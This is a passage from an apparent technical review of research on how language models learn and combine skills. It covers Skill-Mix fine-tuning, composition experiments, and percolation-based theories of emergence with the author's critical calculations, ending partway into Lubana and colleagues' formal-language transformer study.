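| Model and fine-tuning | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, none | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, single skills only | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, one to three skills | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
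| Mistral 7B, single skills only | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B, one to three skills | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

The models improved on combinations of four and five skills, although the new examples combined at most three, and on skills that the examples never combined. The rows for single skills show that better knowledge of each skill explains only part of this improvement. For the literary and rhetorical skills, knowing each skill better helped even less with combining them. Training on single skills raised LLaMA-2's score on single skills from 52% to 87%, but its score on pairs went from 17% to 15%.

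Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general "meta-skill" of combining. The models may have learned only how to do this kind of exercise, such as how to fit several devices into a short text without naming them. The experiment included no other kind of task, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The improvement remained when Claude 3 Opus graded the answers, which rules out the possibility that it came only from GPT-4 giving higher grades to texts in its own style. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds because of the cost.

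Texts with more skills were also more useful for training. After training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which had three skills, LLaMA-2 passed 11% of questions that required combining four skills drawn from the whole list. After training on about 10,000 texts that had one or two skills, it passed 1%.

The counting argument gives weaker evidence of novelty for the fine-tuned models. After the researchers added about 1,000 texts with four skills and excluded common skills from the test, the two models passed 16% and 23% of questions with five literary and rhetorical skills, above the 11% limit. They passed only 5% and 2% of questions with five skills from the other group.

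Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, provide cleaner evidence of new combinations, though on a much simpler task. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each. A prompt could chain up to three operations. For example, sorting 4165 and then adding 1 to each digit gives 2567. They withheld a quarter of the three-step chains from training. With three digits, the model got 96% of the withheld chains right, compared with 100% of those it was trained on. With eight digits, the figures were 74% and 79%. Reversing the digits, however, did not transfer well.

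These answers are either right or wrong, and pretraining is unlikely to have covered the artificial notation for the operations. But the model had practised the operations in pairs and in other chains of three. The experiment therefore shows that it could extend a familiar way of combining operations to new cases, but not that it could have worked out how to combine them from examples of each operation alone.

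Another experiment by Berthon and colleagues suggests that practice in combining operations matters a great deal. They froze the model and taught it a new operation by adding a few trainable entries to its vocabulary, then tested that operation together with one left out of this training. For an operation that replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, average accuracy on such pairs was 36% after training on the operation alone, 60% when the training also included pairs, and 85% when it also included chains of three. The number of training examples was the same each time. In the first case, accuracy varied widely depending on which operation was left out, but the trend agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for language skills.

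A study by Wei and colleagues appears to show a sudden jump in performance. They used a taxonomy of skills to generate training examples, trained a model on 4,000 instructions that each required one skill, and then added 500 examples that combined skills. When each added example combined two skills, the model's score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions, rose from −22.75 to 23.91. Combining more skills per example generally improved the score somewhat further.

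This jump came with a change in the training data, not in scale, and combining skills may not be its only cause. WildBench uses a language model to rate answers, so better-written training examples could raise the score without teaching any new combination of skills. In the same study, training a Qwen chatbot on 52,000 older, simpler instructions lowered its score from 45.4 to −11.4, probably more because it wrote its answers differently than because it lost skills. Three chatbots that could already follow instructions scored only 0.3 to 2.1 points higher than their original versions after training on 4,000 of the new examples.

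### When examples of the parts do harm

A model may have every skill it needs and still not recognise that a task calls for more than one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested 12 open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on nine tasks that each combine two simple ones. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "give the opposites" and a hash sign after them means "swap the words", so the correct answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor".

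The prompt contained examples of each simple task and usually some of the combined task, in random order. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks generally made the models worse. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per simple task went from 2 to 30.

In their wrong answers, models often carried out only one of the two operations, and the more examples of opposites they had seen, the more often they gave the opposites without swapping them. This suggests that they matched the question to whichever examples looked similar, mostly by the symbols. When Liu and colleagues used different symbols in the combined examples and the question than in the simple examples, adding simple examples made little difference.

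Examples that spelled out the intermediate step did not reliably help either, because models could apply a skill at the wrong step. Rewriting each simple example as a combined example with a missing step did improve accuracy. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out how the examples fitted together rather than in performing the operations.

These results count against a broad conclusion that people sometimes draw from the theory, that a model good enough at individual skills will combine them whenever a task requires it. They do not contradict Arora and Goyal's theorem, which concerns skills learned in training and texts like the training data, because these models had to learn the meaning of the symbols from the prompt. Most of the models are several generations old, and the tests do not show whether current ones make the same mistake.

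### The status of the doubling rule

The comparison of LLaMA-2 models in *Skill-Mix* is the closest thing to a test of the doubling rule. The smallest and largest of these models share their training data and methods but differ tenfold in size.

But the rule also requires ten times as much data, and both models trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants for the Chinchilla law, the increase in size alone reduces the excess loss by a factor of 1.7. If the smaller model can handle two skills, the larger one should handle three or four. The smaller model passed 5% of questions with two skills, and the larger one passed 2% with three and none with four. These differences of a few questions in 100 are too small to support or refute the rule.

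The figures from the more generous grader, LLaMA-2-70B, appear to fit the rule better. It passed the smaller model on 53% of questions with two skills, and the larger one on 47% with three skills and 40% with four. However, each level had only 30 questions, and the researchers found that this grader favoured models from its own family.

Size also predicts performance poorly when models differ in other ways. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did no better than the largest LLaMA-2. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on about 14,000 examples, it passed 33% of questions with three skills from the whole list. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chatbot had passed 1% under the same rule against naming skills, so the fine-tuning made more difference than a fivefold increase in size. Any comparison of finished chatbots may reflect how their developers fine-tuned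 them.

Later papers sometimes overstate the evidence for the rule, including two that don't test it. Zhao and colleagues describe Arora and Goyal's prediction as a gradual increase in the number of skills with model size, and write that *Skill-Mix* "validated" it. The scores support an increase, but not the rule's factor of two. Berthon and colleagues repeat the factor of two as a theoretical result, but apply it to an increase in parameters alone, when the rule also requires a matching increase in data.

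To test the rule properly, researchers could train models with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They would generate the training text artificially from known skills and withhold many of the possible combinations. They would then find the largest number of skills each model can combine while still answering half of the questions on withheld combinations correctly. If the rule holds and the smallest model manages two skills, the others should manage about four and eight. The questions should require the skills to interact, so that a model cannot pass by using them one after the other. Several training runs at each size would show how much of the difference between sizes is due to chance.

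Artificial text also lets experimenters calculate the lowest possible loss, and therefore the exact excess loss, because they know the process that generates the text, which nobody knows for human writing. Experimenters could then test the version of Arora and Goyal's rule that is stated in terms of loss. Using checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a single run, they could check whether errors on pairs of skills after the excess loss halves have the same distribution as errors on single skills had before.

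Researchers could also repeat the experiment with skills that cluster as they do in ordinary text. If the number of skills doubled only when skills mixed at random, the rule would be of little use for forecasting real models.

### When simple and composite tasks appear in training

There is more evidence on the order in which abilities appear, because several developers have published checkpoints of their models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses these checkpoints to test its "implicit curriculum hypothesis", that models learn skills in a stable order, with composite tasks not before their parts. The main comparison covers ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from four families: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia, and the pair Amber and Crystal, which were trained on very different mixtures of text and code.

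The researchers took about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. They tested each checkpoint on 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, capitalising a letter, translating a word, resolving a pronoun or adding numbers. Another 38 tasks chained such operations. One required the model to turn "run" into "RUNNING", and another to translate "hola" into English and spell the result backwards, giving "olleh".

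In the main analysis, a task counted as emerging at the first checkpoint where the model answered more than 80% of the task's questions exactly right. If a model had not learned a task by the end of the run, the researchers assigned the task a date after the run ended, using the same date for all such tasks.

The order was similar across models. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early, followed by changes of case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally harder and composite tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87 even though they were trained on different data.

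This agreement depends on how one decides when an ability has emerged. When the researchers instead used the first checkpoint at which a model reached 80% of its own best score on a task, the average correlation fell to 0.50 and the lowest to 0.08. They reasonably argue that this relative measure is misleading, because a weak model can reach 80% of a very low best score without being able to do the task.

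The fixed threshold can also make two models agree closely just because they fail at the same tasks, since all the tasks that a model never learns tie for last place. This probably raised the correlations, because models scored near zero throughout training on most composite tasks that involve spelling a word backwards. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models share an order of difficulty than that they learn tasks at the same points in training.

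Composite tasks emerged after their parts, as predicted, in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 of the other cases they emerged before one part, and in three they emerged before both. If the order were random and there were no ties, a task with two parts would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time, so the results are far from random. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because it is unclear what the 76 cases are when the paper lists only 38 composite tasks.

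Ties also count in favour of the hypothesis. A part and a composite that emerged between the same two checkpoints would get the same date, even if the composite came first. Twenty checkpoints over a trillion tokens are about 50 billion tokens apart, though the paper gives roughly 20 billion. A composite task that a model never learned would also count as emerging no earlier than its parts.

Some tests of individual skills do not match what the composite tasks require. The capitalisation test uses single letters, while the composite tasks use whole words. A model could pass that test long before it could capitalise a word, so it would learn the composite later even if combining the skills added no difficulty. The opposite mismatch may explain the clearest exceptions, the three cases in which a model learned the composite before either part. All three involve finding a first letter. The test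 of that skill alone uses a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks use a single word, which may well be easier.

The hypothesis allows a composite task to emerge either after its parts or at the same time, so the study cannot distinguish explanations that predict a delay from those that predict none. To do so, researchers would need checkpoints close enough together to measure how long a composite task takes to emerge after its last part. They would also need to test the parts using the same words as the composite task.

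The study's attempt to predict learning curves is more informative about whether simple skills are enough to account for composite ones. For each task, the researchers extracted a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal activity when it does the task correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the predicted accuracy was off by an average of 7 percentage points when the comparison included other composite tasks, and by 21 points when it included only simple ones. The error was larger with only simple tasks in all nine models tested, by an average of 13.5 points.

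The predictions from simple tasks still tended to rise and fall with the actual curves, but they were often too high or too low. Composite tasks seem to share some difficulty that tests of simple tasks do not capture, which fits the finding that models benefit from practice in combining skills. The method cannot yet predict an ability before it appears, because it needs a vector from a model that already answers some of the composite questions correctly.

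## Random graphs in which skills must connect

Several theories hold that composite tasks are harder because the skills they require must be connected. A model may have learned two skills and still fail to combine them because nothing in its training linked them, directly or through other skills. These theories use the mathematics of random graphs, in which a large connected group forms once links reach a certain density.

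### The giant component

In a random graph of S skills, each pair is linked with the same probability p, independently of all other pairs. The average skill then has about c = pS links. A search that starts at one skill and keeps following links finds, on average, c further skills from each one it newly reaches. If c is below 1, the search soon runs out, and the graph consists of small separate clusters. If c is above 1, a giant component connects a fixed share of all skills. The density at which this component first appears, here c = 1, is called the percolation threshold.

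The size of the giant component follows from a short argument. Let g be its share of all skills. A skill is outside it if none of the skill's links leads into it. The average number of such links is cg, and the chance of having none is e^(−cg). Therefore

g = 1 − exp(−cg)

When c is at most 1, the only solution is g = 0. If a task needs four randomly chosen skills and all of them must be in the giant component, the chance of success is g⁴.

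| Links per skill (c) | Share in the giant component (g) | Success on four-skill tasks (g⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

Four-skill tasks are impossible below the connection threshold, and multiplication keeps success low for some way above it. Success climbs from 10% to 90% as c grows from about 1.5 to 3.7. If the number of links grows in proportion to the training data, this rise takes about 2.5 times as much data and would look abrupt on an axis spanning several orders of magnitude.

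The theory also predicts that success rises at a higher c when a task needs more skills. It reaches 50% at c = 1.7 for two skills, 2.2 for four and 2.7 for eight, so doubling the number of skills a task needs adds only about half a link per skill. Under Arora and Goyal's rule, each doubling requires ten times as much data and a network ten times as large.

The threshold is less sharp in a finite graph. At c = 1, the largest cluster typically contains roughly a tenth of the skills if there are 1,000, and about 1% if there are a million. The transition should therefore be sharper in theories that assume more skills.

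### Learning the last unknown skill in a text

Liao and colleagues start from Arora and Goyal's skill-text graph and add a simple learner, which can learn a skill from a text only if it has already learned every other skill the text requires. Once it has learned a skill, it recognises that skill in every text, so the other texts that require it each have one fewer skill left to learn.

The earlier example had three texts: one about Ann's 42 euros (pronouns and addition), one about Tom's missed train (pronouns and irony) and one about planks (addition and unit conversion). Each needs two skills, so a beginner would learn nothing from them, however often it read them. If we add one text that needs only pronouns, "Maria waved. She was smiling", the learner can learn all four skills. It can learn pronouns from the new text, then addition from the text about Ann and irony from the one about Tom.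 Once it knows addition, it can learn unit conversion from the text about planks.

Receivers of digital messages use the same procedure to recover symbols lost in transmission. In a low-density parity-check code, the sender adds equations that the symbols of the message must satisfy. The receiver can solve any equation with only one missing symbol, and filling in that symbol may leave another equation with only one missing. The process either recovers every missing symbol or gets stuck, depending on how many were missing at the start.

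For the learner, let k be the average number of skills per text, R the number of training texts per skill, and q the share of skills that remain unknown at the end. A text can teach a particular skill if it contains no other unknown skill, which has probability e^(−kq). The average skill occurs in kR texts and remains unknown only if none of them can teach it. This gives

q = exp(−kR e^(−kq))

If k is below about 2.7, q falls smoothly as R grows. For larger k, q drops suddenly at R = e^u/(ku), where u is the larger solution of 1/u + ln u = ln k. This formula matches the thresholds of about 1, 1.5 and 2.5 that Liao and colleagues read from their computed curves for k = 3, 4 and 5.

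| Skills per text (k) | Texts per skill at the jump (R) | Skills known just before | Skills known just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 46% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 30% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 23% | nearly 100% |
| 8 | 18.4 | 13% | nearly 100% |

This is a discontinuous change, whereas the giant component grows smoothly from zero. Feedback causes the jump, because each learned skill makes more texts useful.

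The threshold rises steeply with k because texts with a single unknown skill become rare. Arora and Goyal expect models to learn skills better from complex text, provided that the loss falls equally fast on it. That condition does not hold in this model, because a beginner learns almost nothing from complex text until it has enough easy text to start the cascade.

The theory cannot predict where the jump falls in a real training run, because small changes in its assumptions move the jump a long way. With 10,000 skills and texts of 100 tokens, the jump comes after 18 million tokens if k is 8 and after 13 billion if k is 16. The jump also comes earlier if the learner can handle two unknown skills in one text, in which case the thresholds for k = 4 and k = 5 fall to about 0.5 and 0.6 texts per skill.

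After training, Liao and colleagues link two learned skills if some training text contains both. A learned skill occurs in kR texts, each with about k other skills, and the learner knows a share 1 − q of those. The skill therefore has about k²R(1 − q) links, and the giant component appears when this number exceeds 1. With k = 1, that happens at about 1.5 texts per skill, although learning is smooth. With k = 5, the condition holds at about one text per skill, before learning jumps, when the learner knows only 4% of the skills. The cascade of learning therefore causes the jump, and the giant component then expands because there are more learned skills to connect. Liao and colleagues instead describe skills and their associations as arriving together at the jump. The condition also assumes that the learner acquires skills independently, which they give as the reason their simulations depart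 from the theory when k is 1 or 2.

Two extensions predict the order in which skills emerge. In one, each specialised skill requires an average of three basic skills, and specialised training follows general training. Each stage has a threshold of about one text per skill when k = 3, and specialised texts achieve little unless the general stage has reached its threshold. In the other, skills belong to different subjects but occur in the same texts. The subjects' thresholds then coincide, so whole subjects should emerge together.

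Nodes and links represent the same things as in Arora and Goyal's graph. Researchers can count the texts, but Liao and colleagues call the skills behind English text latent and difficult to characterise. They choose k and the learner's rule by hand, fit nothing to real data and present only calculations and simulations. The theory does not include the language model's parameters, so it can explain a jump that comes with more text but not one that comes with a larger model. They think the theory is difficult to test on natural language and suggest training small transformers on an artificial language, such as a simple programming language.

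### Concepts, layers and plateaus

Nayak and Varshney account for model size by placing concepts between texts and skills. A concept is a unit of knowledge that takes up a fixed number of parameters, so a network ten times as large can hold ten times as many concepts. The network learns concepts from texts through the same cascade as before and builds skills from them.

They first use this model to explain how developers should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more text. If each text contains six concepts, as they assume, the formula above gives a jump at about 4.5 texts per concept. Parameters go unused when the network can hold more concepts than it can learn from the text, and some of the text is wasted when the network is too small. The best ratio of text to parameters therefore stays nearly fixed, so the two should grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann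 and colleagues had found in their experiments.

The theory derives that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, but not how many tokens there should be per parameter. Nayak and Varshney set 200,000 parameters per concept and 800,000 tokens per text. At 4.5 texts per concept, this comes to 18 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that developers often use. Texts of 80,000 tokens would have given a ratio of about 2. The length they chose is also odd, because a text as long as several novels should involve more than six concepts.

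The skills come in 100 layers, from basic to advanced, with 1,000 skills in each. A skill requires several skills from the layer below. Two skills in the same layer are linked if the network has all their prerequisites and enough different pairs of their concepts occurred together in training texts. The threshold is about one pair in the lowest layer and about 1,100 in the highest.

They then assume that if a model has seen skill A with B and B with C, it can combine A with C. Under this rule, a model can combine any two skills with a path between them, and it succeeds at a task of m skills with probability at least g^m.

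The assumption that a model can combine any two skills joined by a path is very strong. Among 1,000 skills there are 499,500 pairs. With an average of two links per skill, training directly connects only 1,000 of these pairs, but paths connect about 317,000. A typical path has roughly ten links, so the model is supposed to combine two skills that are linked only through about nine others. The digit experiments by Berthon and colleagues give the assumption some support, since practising a new operation in pairs helped the model combine it with a withheld one. But they did not vary path length. If success falls with every additional link, a path is not enough, and the size of the giant component is a poor measure of what a model can do.

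The layers produce successive jumps because an upper layer cannot connect before the one below it. Suppose each skill needs five prerequisites, and half of the lower layer is in its giant component. Two upper skills can link only if all ten of their prerequisites are in that component, which has a probability of 1/1,024. Even if the training texts brought every pair together often enough, each of the 1,000 upper skills would have only 0.98 links on average, just below the threshold of one. If the giant component grows from 50% to 60% of the lower layer, the average rises to 6 links, and the formula puts 99.7% of the upper layer in its own giant component.

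However, this result depends on Nayak and Varshney's mistaken assumption that the links in a layer are independent. A skill with a missing prerequisite lacks all its links at once. In the calculation, a prerequisite counts as acquired if it belongs to the lower layer's giant component. If that component contains 60% of the lower layer, only 0.6⁵, or 8%, of the upper skills have all five prerequisites. The upper layer's giant component can therefore contain at most 8% of its layer, not 99.7%. For it to contain 90%, the lower component would have to contain 98% of the lower skills. With the mistake corrected, upper layers would still fill up later, but they would do so according to the product rule, without the sudden rise in the example.

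This correction weakens the explanation of plateaus less, since that explanation needs only abilities that arrive at different scales. Accuracy on a benchmark that requires skills from a single layer has one steep rise. If a benchmark's questions are spread widely around a middle layer, the separate rises blend into a smooth one. Nayak and Varshney also simulate a benchmark whose questions come from three groups of layers, with 40% around layer 20, 40% around layer 60 and the rest around layer 95. Accuracy should then level off near 40% and again near 80%.

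They infer that a plateau may mean another jump is coming. It could equally be a ceiling caused by wrong answer keys or by questions that no larger model will solve. To predict whether another jump will come, one would have to assign the questions to layers before training the larger model.

A node in a skill layer would correspond to an ability of the network, and a link between two nodes would correspond to an ability to use both together. Tests could in principle reveal both kinds of ability, but Nayak and Varshney do not run any and set the numbers of layers, skills and prerequisites by hand. They compare only the scaling part of the theory with data, and the jumps and plateaus come from simulations. The scaling part gives a lower bound on excess loss, which they plot beside the empirical law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The gap between the curves could mean either that the bound is loose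 or that better architectures are possible.

### Searching the graph at answer time

Both theories treat a trained model as either able or unable to do a task, though many current models do better when they reason longer. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe reasoning as a walk through the skill graph. A task needs m skills in a fixed order. At each step, the model may pick a wrong skill, or pick the right one but fail to apply it. After either failure, it tries again without losing earlier progress, until it runs out of steps. A step takes 25 tokens in most of their examples.

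Suppose a task needs five skills and each step has a 50% chance of success. With five steps, the language model must succeed every time, and the product rule gives a probability of 3%. With ten steps, it needs at least five successes, and the probability rises to 62%. With twenty steps, the probability is over 99%. In this framework, longer reasoning helps by allowing more attempts, assuming that the language model detects every failure and retains all earlier information. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue or forgetting would change the result and could make several short attempts better than one long one.

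Longer reasoning can also make the gains from a larger model look more sudden, even without a giant component. Suppose a larger model raises the chance of success per step from 1% to 2% on a task that needs a single skill. Accuracy then rises by one percentage point with one step, but from 39% to 64% with fifty steps.

The giant component limits what reasoning can achieve. In the full theory, the success rate is g^m multiplied by the probability that the walk finishes in time. If g is 58%, the success rate on a four-skill task cannot exceed 12%, however long the model reasons. The only way around this limit is to solve the task in another layer. For example, a task that needs four advanced skills with two prerequisites each might be solved with eight simpler skills instead. This takes more steps, but the lower layer is better connected, so a smaller model can succeed if it has enough time.

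Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also redefined the links between skills. They report that the 2024 version sometimes predicted higher accuracy when developers moved away from the best ratio of tokens to parameters, contrary to experiments. In the new version, two skills are linked if the network has learned both and their prerequisites, even if they never appeared together in training.

This repair removes the need for a percolation threshold. If a network has acquired 300 of the 10,000 skills in a layer, those 300 are all linked to each other and to nothing else, so the largest cluster contains 3% of the layer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues still use the formula for independent links, which gives an average of nine links per skill and puts 99.99% of the layer in the giant component.

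They then reuse the probability that a skill has been acquired as the chance that an attempt to apply it succeeds. That treats a missing skill as an unreliable one. Trying again helps a model that sometimes fails to apply a skill it has, as in the execution model behind the product rule, but it does not help a model that never learned the skill.

Unlike the other two papers, this one compares its accuracy curves with the scores of real models. These were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, tested with different amounts of reasoning on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. Their scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues chose the theory's constants to reproduce this pattern. They assumed, for example, that the questions need 2 to 15 skills from layers 60 to 70, and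 that half of the model's choices of skill are perfectly directed.

A concept takes up 2,500 parameters in this theory, compared with 200,000 in the earlier one, and a text has 10,000 tokens instead of 800,000. The ratio of tokens per text to parameters per concept is still four, so the recommended balance of data and parameters hardly changes, but a network of a given size now holds 80 times as many concepts. Nobody has counted the concepts in a network, so there is no measurement for choosing between the two theories' values.

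The paper also fits data on repeated attempts at competition mathematics problems. It assumes that a model cannot solve some problems and that its success rates on the others follow a flexible distribution. The resulting curves match the share of problems that Llama 3 and other open models solve at least once in a given number of attempts. This fit does not use the skill graph, so it does not test whether skills must connect.

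### Uneven skills and separate fields

The most serious objection to all three models is that real skills are neither equally common nor linked at random. This unevenness does not remove the threshold, but it usually makes the giant component appear earlier.

Let d be the number of links of a skill and let angle brackets denote averages. If one starts with a given random network and keeps only some of its links, a giant component exists when the share kept exceeds

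⟨d⟩ / (⟨d²⟩ − ⟨d⟩)

*Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) applies this standard result to finding the causes of faults in computer networks. A few skills with very many links raise the average of d² far more than the average of d, which lowers the threshold.

Suppose that 90% of skills have one link and 10% have eleven, an average of two. A giant component then exists if at least 18% of the links are present, or 0.36 links per skill, compared with one link per skill in the uniform case. But with all links present, it contains 59% of the skills instead of 80%, because many skills with one link are joined only to each other. Success on random four-skill tasks is 13% instead of 40%.

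Uneven skill frequencies also move the jump in the cascade of Liao and colleagues. With k = 5 and equally common skills, the jump comes at 2.5 texts per skill. If the frequencies instead follow an exponential distribution with the same average, the same reasoning gives 1.3 texts per skill. The share of known skills then jumps from 13% to 86%, and learning the rarest skills takes more text. Uneven frequencies therefore weaken predictions of where the jump occurs more than they weaken the prediction that a jump occurs.

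Skills that fall into separate fields are harder to accommodate. If most links join skills within the same field, such as law or mathematics, each field can form its own large cluster at a different time. This would produce several thresholds, and a language model could combine skills well within each field but fail to combine them across fields. In Nayak and Varshney's theory, a single link between the legal and mathematical clusters would let the model combine any legal skill with any mathematical one. This implausible result again comes from assuming that a path of any length is as good as a direct link.

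Researchers would first have to measure the links between skills to find out how uneven or clustered they are. Zhao describes the nodes in percolation theories as concepts or regularities of grammar, and the links as "compositional compatibilities", but this is too general for an experimenter to know what to record. *CurLL* (2025) takes a practical approach, arranging skills in developmental stages and using a language model to predict which ones are prerequisites of others, with a strength from 1 to 5. Skills in early stages mostly have fewer prerequisites, as they should, but some links are wrong, including one from an English skill in the second stage to a science skill in the first. Such a graph also reflects a language model's predictions about skills, which may differ from how a network learns them.

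Testing behaviour would be more direct. With 100 skills, researchers could test all 4,950 pairs at successive checkpoints of a training run and link two skills when the model reliably combines them. They could then check whether success on larger combinations begins when the graph forms a giant component, and whether success depends on the distance between the skills in the graph.

An experiment on the training data could test whether connection is the cause. Networks in which a few nodes have far more links than the rest mostly stay connected when random nodes are removed, but quickly break into separate pieces when the most connected nodes are removed. Researchers could train one model without the texts that join the most connected skills to others, and a second model without an equal number of randomly chosen texts. They would have to replace the removed texts with others that teach the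 same skills separately, so that both models performed equally well on the individual skills. If skills must connect, the first model should learn to combine them much later than the second.

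## Percolation in transformers trained on a formal language

None of the skill graphs described so far came from a trained network. As Liao and colleagues recommend, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language. Because they wrote its rules, they knew which combinations of words were valid and which of those had appeared in training. They could therefore compare when the network began to accept valid combinations that had not appeared in training with when a graph of the combinations that had appeared should form a giant component.

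### A definition with three conditions

Lubana and colleagues define emergence more strictly than Wei and colleagues do. As data, computation or model size grows, performance on a task that needs the ability must improve discontinuously. Several tasks must improve in this way at the same time. The network must also be learning some regularity in the data at that moment, and progress on the ability must follow the learning of that regularity.

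By this definition, the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic would count as emergence only after someone identified the regularity the larger models had learned and the other tasks they had improved at as a result. Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave "regularity" undefined, except to say that learning one should make later tasks easier. For example, a network that learns the word order of a language should get better at every task that needs well-formed sentences. They compare a test of word order to an order parameter in physics, which measures how far a structure has formed, such as the alignment of particles in a freezing liquid. If they are right, developers could identify the regularity a group of tasks depends on, test for it directly, and expect a model to improve at those tasks soon after learning it.

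In practice, Lubana and colleagues apply the discontinuity condition loosely, by looking for a visible jump or bend in the learning curve. They wrote "nonlinear" in the preprint and "discontinuous" in the published paper. Almost every learning curve is nonlinear, and measurements at separate points in training cannot prove that a curve is discontinuous.

### The language and the network

A grammar first produces a string of parts of speech, such as adjective, subject, adverb, verb, preposition, adjective, object. A program then fills in the words. In English, the result might be "tall man slowly walked to small library", though the actual words are codes such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496". Grammar alone would also allow "tall telephone walked", so the language has type constraints, rules about which words may occur together.

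The standard version has 900 entities, which serve as subjects and objects, and 18,000 properties. They are divided equally into ten classes, which are like the categories of humans or household objects. Every property of a class is valid for every entity in that class, which makes 1.62 million valid pairs. The training sentences use a random 15% of these, or about 243,000. An entity therefore occurs with about 270 of its 1,800 valid properties, and the network has to infer the rest.

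Descriptive sentences give an entity a property, as in "the man was tall". Relative sentences connect a subject and an object through one of 200 verbs, and type constraints determine which entities can appear with which verb.

The network was a transformer with two blocks, each containing two attention heads, the components that let it draw on earlier words. It trained for up to 100,000 updates (iterations), each on 128 freshly generated sentences, so the number of iterations also measures the amount of data. In 80% of the examples, the network had to write any valid sentence (free generation). In 10% it had to unscramble the words of a sentence, and in the other 10% it had to write a sentence containing given words. The researchers generally averaged results over three runs with different random seeds.

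### Three phases of learning

After about 100 iterations, the network began to write grammatical sentences. It also started to put more words in the right place when unscrambling, although it still did poorly on the task overall.

At around 1,000 iterations, just as the network's grammar score first reached its maximum, its combinations of subject, verb and object went from almost always invalid to almost always valid. Soon afterwards it became much better at unscrambling and at writing sentences with given words, mainly where the sentences required no knowledge of properties. Only slightly more than 10% of the properties it gave to entities were valid, which is what choosing among the ten classes at random would achieve. It is unsurprising that properties lagged behind verbs, since by then training had included each verb hundreds of times and each property only about twice.

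The third phase began at around 10,000 iterations. The score for valid properties, which had been nearly flat, started to rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of iterations and reached 30% to 35%. Scores on the other two tasks followed after a short delay. Percolation theory predicts this kind of bend in the curve, rather than a jump, because a giant component grows continuously from zero.

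The figure of 10,000 iterations is approximate. In their appendix, Lubana and colleagues place the corresponding bend in the loss curves between 1,000 and 7,000 iterations, depending on the number of properties. They also examined which earlier words the network used to choose a property, and found that it did not begin to rely much more on the subject until after 30,000 iterations.

All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the phases, because the loss on the separate tasks also fell at the boundaries between phases. However, the fall at the start of the third phase was small and is visible only in an enlarged plot.

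### Whether the network went beyond memorised pairs

Percolation is relevant only if the network accepted pairs it had never seen. Lubana and colleagues argue that it did, because its score was higher than memorisation alone could explain. They assume that a network needs to see a pair four times to memorise it. They calculate that by 10,000 iterations, memorised pairs could have raised the score from 10% to about 15%, or 20% at best. The network later reached 30% to 35%.

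That comparison is too favourable, because memory also improves as training continues. By their own formula, a network that only memorised would reach 25% after about 30,000 iterations. (The formula as printed takes the larger of two numbers where it must mean the smaller.)

A more serious problem is that the formula suits a test that draws a valid pair at random and checks whether the network has learned it. In free generation, the network generates the pair itself, so a network that had memorised one property for each entity and always used that one would score 100% without generalizing at all.

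A more realistic network would use properties about as often as the training text does. After 20,000 iterations, about 27% of the permitted pairs would have occurred at least four times. A network that had memorized only those pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 34%. The observed score therefore does not show that the network generalized.

Another of their measurements is more convincing. They compared the probability that the network gave to grammatical sentences with permitted pairs, those with any valid pair (including pairs absent from training), and those that broke the type constraints. Sentences with permitted pairs were only very slightly more probable than sentences with any valid pair, while sentences that broke the constraints were far less probable. If the network had memorised pairs without learning the classes, the gap between the first two kinds should have been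 large.

This measurement still mixes properties with verbs. Relative sentences contain no properties, so including them makes the first gap look smaller. A wrong verb alone could also make a sentence improbable. Restricting the comparison to descriptive sentences would resolve this. The network probably did learn something about the classes, but the published scores don't show how much of the third phase came from this and how much from memory.

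### The threshold for a graph with two sides

The theory represents the pairs a network has seen as a bipartite graph, with entities on one side and properties on the other. Suppose the network has read that a man walks, that a man is stoic, that a lawyer walks and that a telephone rings. It has not read that a lawyer is stoic, but a path connects "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walks" and "man". No path connects "lawyer" to "rings". In the theory, a path means that the two words belong to the same class and can occur together.

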